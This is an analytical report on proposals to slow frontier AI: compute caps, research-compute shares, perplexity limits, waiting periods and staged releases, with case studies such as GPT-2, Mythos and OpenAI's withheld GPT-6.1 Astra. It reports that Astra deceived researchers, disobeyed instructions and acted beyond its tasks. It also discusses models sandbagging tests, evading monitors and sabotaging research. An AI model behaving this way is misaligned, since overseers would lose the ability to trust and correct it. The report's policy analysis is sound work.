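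A fixed cap also helps while it lasts by slowing the growth of effective compute. Suppose training runs would triple in size each year without the cap, and efficiency rises sixfold a year either way. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year without the cap and sixfold with it. That is 4.2 doublings a year without the cap and 2.6 with it, a reduction of a bit more than a third.

Ending a cap is also difficult, because developers who keep improving their methods while the cap falls accumulate progress that they aren't allowed to use. After two years at the sixfold rate, a developer that went back to runs of 10²⁶ operations would gain 36-fold in effective compute at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one, and that rivals could also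 steal the unused methods. They propose limiting research on algorithms as well as training.

### How little computing Anthropic needed

The case against a fixed cap on computing power became much stronger in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

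*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure apparently includes reinforcement learning. The figure applies only to "most" models, however, and one reply to the post suggests that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶. If so, a cap at that level would have stopped Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 but allowed most of the others.

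In March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Over the next year and a half, its models improved greatly, but most were still trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A cap based on outside estimates will be too loose if those estimates are too high. Suppose outsiders believe that the best model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a government sets the cap there to freeze the frontier. If the true figure was 8 × 10²⁵, developers can use almost four times as much computing as that model took before the cap restrains anyone. backslashN has a similar worry about plans for international agreements, some of which would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that only large, monitored groups of chips could exploit them.

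Laws that use a computing threshold to decide which developers they cover have the same problem. A developer may cross the threshold if it accepts the duties that then apply, so the threshold isn't a cap. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also expected the 10²⁵ threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation easier to trust. But with progress at sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of it.

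Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims can both be true if the computing that matters most goes into the research behind a training run. A limit on the share of computing used for research would directly restrict that computing.

### Limiting the share spent on research

The most detailed version of a cap on computing power is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027". It proposes that the US government require each frontier company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it makes public. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, but the company could still earn money from its existing models.

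The safety share has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. If a company must publish the code and results, it has little reason to use that share for capability work, since it would be funding research for its competitors. But safety researchers may avoid testing their company's best production code for fear of leaking it. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, with some exceptions for secret code, and raise it once the rules were working. Its modelling still assumes that the 25% spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of capability research would.

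Companies could also cheat through their customers. A friendly firm might use a company's models to generate training data, have that work counted as serving customers, and sell the data back to the company. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers do.

The government would measure the capability of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. If a new algorithm let the companies do twice as much with the remaining 5%, the tests should eventually reveal it, and the government could cut the 5%. A cap on operations has no built-in way to correct for better algorithms.

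*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the bookkeeping that a scheme like this depends on. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the time, the model and the data. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor checks the result. In the paper's illustration, the share of computing power used for advancing capabilities drops from 66% to 20%.

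In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to settle which activities count as capability work. The definition hardest to cheat would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some safety research and product development, but when in doubt they count an activity as capability work, because mislabelling a harmless project does less harm than missing a harmful one.

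Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive them. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error is tolerable for a company allowed to use 20%, but a company allowed only 5% could be using 11%, more than double its limit.

A cap on the share of computing used for capability research also lets the absolute amount grow with the company's total. If a company with 100 units of computing cuts its capability research from 66 units to 20, and its total triples each year, the same 20% comes to 60 units after one year and passes the original 66 about a month later. The government would have to keep lowering the share, or limit total hardware as well.

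The AI Futures Project concedes that constant shares have a deeper flaw, which is that most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and the models are good enough to help with safety research.

Its alternative is to cap the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The simple version allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which makes it a long waiting period. The more complicated version allows only models below a set score on a general scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Either version slows companies little while AI contributes little to research, and restrains them more as AI contributes more. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule with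 little objection. The rule also delays when a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor. Auditors would have to be able to recognise AI research. The group recommends choosing between this rule and the minimum shares rather than adopting both.

The cap on research models addresses runaway acceleration more directly than the minimum shares do. But the minimum shares are easier to express as a number that a company can publish, so they are a better first commitment for a developer acting alone.

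### Limits on capability itself

OpenAI has proposed capping measures that are closer to capability than computing power is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the pre-training loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about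 2.7.

Perplexity improves when a developer uses more computing power in pre-training or better pre-training methods. A limit on perplexity therefore does not weaken as pre-training becomes more efficient, which is a major advantage over a limit on computing operations.

A perplexity cap doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would restrain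 more today, because pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's response shared Anthropic's own loss curve and listed drawbacks of a limit on pre-training. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that the limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these warnings as a verdict that the limit would not work, but Kaplan was milder. He wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks, and that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures.

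Developers could also manipulate the perplexity score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick immediately, but subtler ones exist, and some changes are genuinely ambiguous, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party does the judging, because a flawed limit could be improved later. They also warn that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find its own way around the cap.

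On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that continuing to build AI and limiting how far it surpasses people are both ways to keep people in control. They ask for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

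Very little of this is a commitment yet. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The essay offers perplexity as a measure and says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair at present, since a limit that nobody has set and that may always move restrains no one. But nobody knows which level of superintelligence is safe, so a fixed ceiling would be hard to defend, and it is reasonable for the limits to evolve. The proposal lacks a first number and an independent judge to decide when that number may change.

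### Counting operations or testing models

The strongest argument for limiting computing power is that inspectors can check compliance. They can count chips and read logs, and large groups of chips are hard to hide because of the buildings and electricity they need. Counting chips also avoids a weakness of capability tests, which is that a model could recognise that it is being tested and underperform. The AI Futures Project adds that a computing limit applies to every frontier company equally, whereas a judgement about risk gives a hostile government a way to punish a company it dislikes. Bribery is also easier to expose when the rule is clear-cut.

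A cap on capability is more closely tied to the danger than a cap on computing power. Computation does no harm in itself, and a developer might use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can do little damage. A capability cap also covers a dangerous model trained with little computing power, a concern that Anthropic's disclosure makes much more pressing.

But a cap on capability gives companies a reason to want low test scores, when they normally want high ones. Testers already use further training to counter sandbagging, and the AI Futures Project suggests also having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform. A harder problem is that the score comes only after the training. Loss helps a little, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, as Kaplan notes, but it is much less useful for predicting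 particular dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

A fixed cap on single training runs is the weakest of the four limits. It is easy to state and check, but after Kaplan's disclosure it would be hard to choose a number that stopped dangerous models without also catching many ordinary ones within a few years. Such a number is still useful for deciding which companies deserve scrutiny. The most promising design limits the share of computing that goes to capability research and uses capability tests to decide how tight the limit should be. An error in the tests would then make the limit somewhat too loose or too tight, instead of letting a dangerous model through.

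### Whether a developer has capped itself

Outsiders could not see a developer's private cap because, as IT之家 reports, companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Some partial precedents are public, but none is a binding limit on computing power.

The pause clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all depend on what a model can do or how well the company has protected it. None of them caps the number of computing operations. Anthropic's early policy used effective compute, but only to decide when to test a model again.

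Anthropic once came close to a capability cap. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a hard public commitment, and it would have covered only launches.

During its slowdown in August 2026, before its wider halt in September, OpenAI held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. This resembled a compute cap in that size helped determine which runs could go ahead. But OpenAI published no numerical limit and had made no earlier promise about size.

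In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. A developer that wanted to cap the share of computing power it uses for research would need these figures as a baseline. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, but publishing them does not prevent the company from using more computing power for capability research the following month.

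## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Under a waiting period, a developer can finish a new model, test it and usually sell it, but for a fixed time it may not use the model to help build the next one. A limit on research computing, by contrast, lets the developer use its newest model for any research that fits within the limit.

### How a model speeds up its successor

Researchers improve a frontier model by proposing changes to the training recipe, writing the code, running experiments and judging the results. When a model does some of this work faster than people, the next model arrives sooner and does the work faster still. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which suggests that this loop already matters.

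A developer can use a new model to help build the next one without releasing it to customers. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay between companies' own use of a model and its release to grow. A release requires misuse filters, legal review and extra training for ordinary tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps research. In a passage quoted by AdamYedidia (2026) in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

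Some of the worst dangers may arise only after AI has greatly accelerated AI research, according to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. One is that, before regulators could react, a company could gain sole control of an AI workforce more productive than millions of top experts.

### Fourteen days, and the proposed 60 to 90

Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one extreme, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and hardly anyone worries about this. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would then build the next, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between the extremes, and compares it to the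 control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

Under an experimental rule, Anthropic bars each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" from "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days. The model can still do safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The wording also lets Anthropic sell the model during the 14 days or have it write code for ordinary products.

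The law Amodei wants would impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. It would be looser than Anthropic's own rule in two respects. It would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and it would forbid using them to improve future *frontier* models. A company could therefore have a new model write training data for a small, cheap one, which Anthropic's wording appears to rule out.

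Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, but he defends starting with 14 days because even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. A one-day wait would do that too, so his argument supports having a wait but doesn't explain why it should be 14 days. Competition explains the choice of 14 days better. Parekh reports Amodei saying that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times also pointed to pressure from investors, and Häggström concludes that Amodei won't accept the longer wait without a guarantee that rivals will do the same.

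Anthropic "also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model," Amodei wrote, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company limited the use of this model, which Amodei did not name, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He listed this among the "costly delays" Anthropic had accepted.

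That delay depended on work Anthropic had to complete, whereas the 14-day wait ends on a set date. If tests on day 13 show a model trying to evade its monitors, the waiting rule still allows the company to use it in capability research two days later. Anthropic could hold the model back, as it did with the unnamed model, but the rule would not require it to. A better rule would end the wait only when the fixed period had passed and the developer had completed a stated list of tests.

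### How much a wait slows the loop

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to produce each generation of models, and a wait adds its full length to that cycle. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, by about 63%. The developer would complete 3.0 generations a year without a wait, 2.7 with the 14-day wait, and 1.9 with the 75-day wait.

The real effect is smaller because researchers keep working with the previous model. Let *w* be the length of the wait and *k* the speed of research with the new model, relative to its speed with the old one. In *w* days with the old model, researchers complete work that would take *w*/*k* days with the new one, so the time lost is

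*w* × (1 − 1/*k*).

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs less than five days.

| Wait | Increase in a 120-day cycle if all work stops | Increase if work continues and *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 4% |
| 60 days | 50% | 17% |
| 75 days | 63% | 21% |
| 90 days | 75% | 25% |

By the same formula, a wait has more effect when progress is fast. If each new model triples the speed of research, work with the old model goes a third as fast, so a wait delays progress by two-thirds of its length instead of one-third. Generations would also be shorter, so a wait of the same number of days would take up a larger part of each one.

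Teams can reduce the loss further by planning around the wait. Suppose staff normally need ten days to test a new model and connect it to their research tools before they can rely on it. If they do this during a 14-day wait, the rule delays their research by only four days. They can also have the old model write code for experiments that the new one will run on day 15. A 75-day wait is much harder to fill with work the team had to do anyway.

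In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) tried to estimate the total effect over many generations using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which developers gradually automate their own research.

| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
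| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Even so, he considers the 14-day wait "non-negligible". The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's one-time, six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

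In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", but they conclude that his proposals would not. The 60-day result is a delay of about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

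The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model and share its faults. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value. This moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is far larger than any of the delays above, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. The more reliable finding is that even a short wait can cause a total delay longer than the wait itself, because it recurs with every generation.

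### Whether 14 days are worth having

Häggström makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the loss of human control, six 14-day waits delay that loss by 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of that, so his estimate makes the rule he is attacking look more effective than theirs does.

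His main objection is the moral one that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop. If he is right about the danger, a 14-day wait is a feeble response, but his argument doesn't show that a short wait is worse than none.

Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind such steps. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a leading company's good practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate", and that the company also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. On this view, every developer could adopt a voluntary waiting period and still leave the world in danger.

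Some of the pressure on Anthropic is for a ban on self-improvement, which would go much further than a 14-day wait. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters called for such a ban outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

Lifland, too, wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China. He still welcomes the experiment because it lets a company practise the technique. The 14-day wait also lets a company earn trust by keeping a small promise. To comply, Anthropic has to decide which models the rule covers, restrict who can use them and for what, and keep records. It would need the same arrangements for a 90-day wait, and can find their faults now, while a mistake would do little harm.

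### Which models and which research count

Whether the rule covers a model just below the frontier depends on what "advances the frontier" means, and on whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but exceptionally good at running machine learning experiments might not advance the frontier on a general index, yet it could speed up research more than a model that did.

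The word "significantly" in the proposed law leaves a larger loophole. Suppose the law counted a gain of five points on some index as significant. A developer could use five new models in its own research, one after another, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without ever waiting. To prevent this, the law could compare each new model with the best one that has already completed its wait.

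During a long training run, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from two-thirds of the way through may already be better than the developer's previous finished model. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins "after training", so on a literal reading the company could use the checkpoint in research while the run continues, though that would defeat the purpose of the rule. It is also unclear when training ends, since a developer can keep adding reinforcement learning for months. If every update restarted the wait, researchers might never get to use the model, and if no update did, the model could improve a great deal after its wait had ended. A simpler rule would apply the wait to each checkpoint from the day the developer saves it and exempt only minor updates.

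Some safety research also raises capability. For example, a team might use the new model to study why an older one ignores instructions. If the team finds a fix, the next model will be safer and more useful. The test in Anthropic's wording is what the research is "aimed at", but a researcher can honestly aim at safety and still produce a better training method.

Removing the exemption would be worse in some ways, because the wait is most valuable if safety researchers can study the new model before anyone else relies on it. The AI Futures Project's nine-month version of the wait would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but the group would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Its requirement to publish safety research could also work here, allowing a new model to do that research immediately provided that competitors could read the results.

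### Requiring public release first

Patel supports Amodei's proposal but would add the condition that no model can help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model, it should trust them even less when the model is designing a more capable one.

Patel's rule would require a much longer wait than 14 days. METR was observing an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026. A 14-day wait starting then would have ended on 7 October, 33 days before Anthropic released the model. Under Patel's rule, the wait would last until 7 February 2027. His rule would also extend any deployment hold to capability research. Anthropic recently paused general releases because its misuse filters were not good enough, and under his rule it could not have used the unreleased models to build better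 ones during the pause.

There are two good objections to his argument. First, a model can be too dangerous for the public for reasons that have little to do with research. A company may be unable to stop determined criminals from tricking a model into helping with a weapon, but its own researchers aren't trying to do that. Second, a company eager to start the 90 days would have a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

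AdamYedidia found the essay persuasive overall but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in building its successor. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, which would weaken the evidence because the public could not test the model on that work. His proposal is stronger as a way to keep the public informed, since a company could no longer work with a model for months without outsiders knowing it existed.

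### Minimum intervals between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a minimum wait between major public releases. Developers would agree to start with, for example, two weeks and add two more after each major release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone could check most of the agreement because release dates are public, but the developers would still have to settle which releases were major.

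The slow start makes the agreement easier to accept, but the first steps may have no effect. The post estimates that frontier releases arrive every four to six weeks. A developer that releases every six weeks would not be slowed by minimum intervals of two, four or six weeks, only by the next step of eight. If the agreement instead added two weeks to each developer's normal schedule, it would slow everyone from the start, but outsiders would have to know what that schedule was.

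Longer intervals between releases would give society more time to adapt to each model, and the post recommends that developers use that time for outside testing. The intervals would not slow the loop inside the company, where each model helps build the next. A developer with a 120-day cycle and a 24-week minimum interval could build six generations in two years while releasing only four, and each release would be a bigger jump for the public. If developers also adopted Patel's condition, the interval would slow research too, because a model could not help build its successor before its release.

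## Holding back finished models and releasing them in stages

A developer can adapt a deployment hold or staged release to the model, by extending the hold or stopping the release before it reaches the next group. A minimum interval between releases, by contrast, lasts equally long whether the next model is harmless or dangerous.

Many product launches look like staged releases. Suppose a company offers a new model to its premium subscribers in March, to businesses in April and to everyone in May. Nothing that happens in March could change the plan for April, so this is a marketing schedule. Here is an invented promise that would count:

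> We will give 200 approved organisations access for 30 days. If they or our monitors find more than three working ways around the safeguards, nobody else gets access until we have fixed them and completed another 30 days.

A company running a real staged release can say what it checks between stages and what result would stop it from moving to the next one. If it can't say both, the stages offer no protection beyond a little extra time. Even if it can, outsiders may not know whether a check that every model has passed is strict or meaningless, since they learn most about a check when a model fails it.

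Holds also differ in purpose. Some give the developer time to repair the model or its safeguards, and the developer can use a test to establish when the repairs are finished. Others give the outside world time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could break into. Deciding when to end this second kind of hold is much harder, because the developer has to judge the progress of thousands of other organisations.

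### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a passage in fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company published only the smallest of four versions at first and took nine months to publish the rest.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported or weighed |
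|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of misuse, with little outside evidence yet |
| May | 355 million | How easily people could produce coherent text with each size, and how soon others would copy the model |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

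OpenAI used the intervals between GPT-2 releases to look for misuse and give researchers time to develop ways to detect machine-written text. It also shared the larger versions privately with universities so that they could be studied before public release. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be relied on alone.

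By the test above, GPT-2 was a real staged release with a weak check. OpenAI named what it was watching and could have stopped at any size, but it never published which result would make it stop. Even if readers had rated the largest version's text 9 out of 10 for credibility, no rule would have required OpenAI to withhold it.

In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, OpenAI could protect very few people by holding back the original. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced the model for $672.

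Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have known that in February, so the outcome doesn't make its caution foolish. The episode is better evidence about release procedures than about danger. Holding the model back gave outsiders time to produce useful measurements, but the hold quickly became less useful once others could build the same thing.

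### Mythos Preview and its successors

Seven years later, the danger was easier to demonstrate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it did not plan to offer to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

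The arrangement was meant to prepare the world, and it had no next step for Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards, and intended to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. It would thus use what it learned to decide access to later models. Nobody outside the company could tell how many repairs would be enough, or how good the safeguards would have to be.

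About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which was widely available, and Mythos 5, which DW reported was mostly restricted to vetted organisations. In November it again released both a Fable and a Mythos model for version 5.2.

This pairing resembles a staged release, but ordinary Fable users are not waiting for their turn to use Mythos. Anthropic examines applicants to decide who gets it. A company defending a power grid can therefore use abilities that Anthropic may never want to offer everyone. That seems better than making defenders and the public wait for the same date.

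When a developer releases a restricted version of a model to the public and the full version to an approved group, the public version is only as safe as its safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so anyone who gets around all of Fable's restrictions has, in effect, obtained Mythos. Attackers can also gain access to Mythos through a dishonest employee or a stolen password at an approved organisation. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 92% with 500. Each extension of access therefore needs a new risk check, even when the new applicants are as trustworthy as the existing organisations.

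### The June withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its public release, in response to a US export-control order. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Reports that the US government had the model withdrawn are right about the cause but omit that the order applied only to foreign nationals. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

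CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It had little practical choice, since the alternative was to determine every user's citizenship within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

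Anthropic disagreed with the order that imposed this hold, but the hold took effect the same evening. A voluntary promise is less dependable, because a company free to decide for itself might well have kept selling while it investigated, to avoid a setback to its business. DW called the order a potentially major setback for Anthropic's plan to go public.

The order was a poor model in other respects. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so neither Anthropic nor the public could judge whether it justified the suspension or what would end it. Nationality is also a crude measure of danger, because an American criminal can exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one. The government was also already in dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in March, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government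 'national security' order* (2026) notes. Without giving reasons, the government will find it hard to dispel the suspicion that the June order was retaliation, though the earlier dispute doesn't show that it was.

Amodei had himself called for a government power to block or reverse releases in his June essay. His version would require an assessment by a qualified third party and include protections against political favouritism. It would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. A power with those limits could be as fast as the June order without most of its faults.

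### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, three days after announcing its second halt to training, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, took actions beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

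Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence after a failed attempt is valuable when the obstacle is a bug, but it also leads a model to look for a way round a missing permission.

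News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont reported a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model. Both were partly right. As far as is known, GPT-6.1 never went on sale, but by mid-November Epoch AI was testing a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI has released. So customers waited some weeks for a better Astra. The new version number doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 from release.

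This is the best evidence that a release check can lead a developer to refuse a launch. OpenAI had finished the product and planned its launch, but the safety team's objections prevailed. Refusing was also fairly easy, because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month and was so popular that OpenAI was short of computing power to serve it. A company whose older product was losing customers to a rival would have found it much harder to wait.

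OpenAI did not publish the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders don't know how far short it fell or whether the company would apply the same standard next time. A better commitment would state what rate of deceptive or unauthorised actions rules out release and which tests measure it.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", in a passage Johnson quotes. The pause, which pushed back some launches, was to last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that examine users' requests and a model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had found that they were not yet good enough for more capable models. Many readers confused this pause with the delay to Anthropic's next training run.

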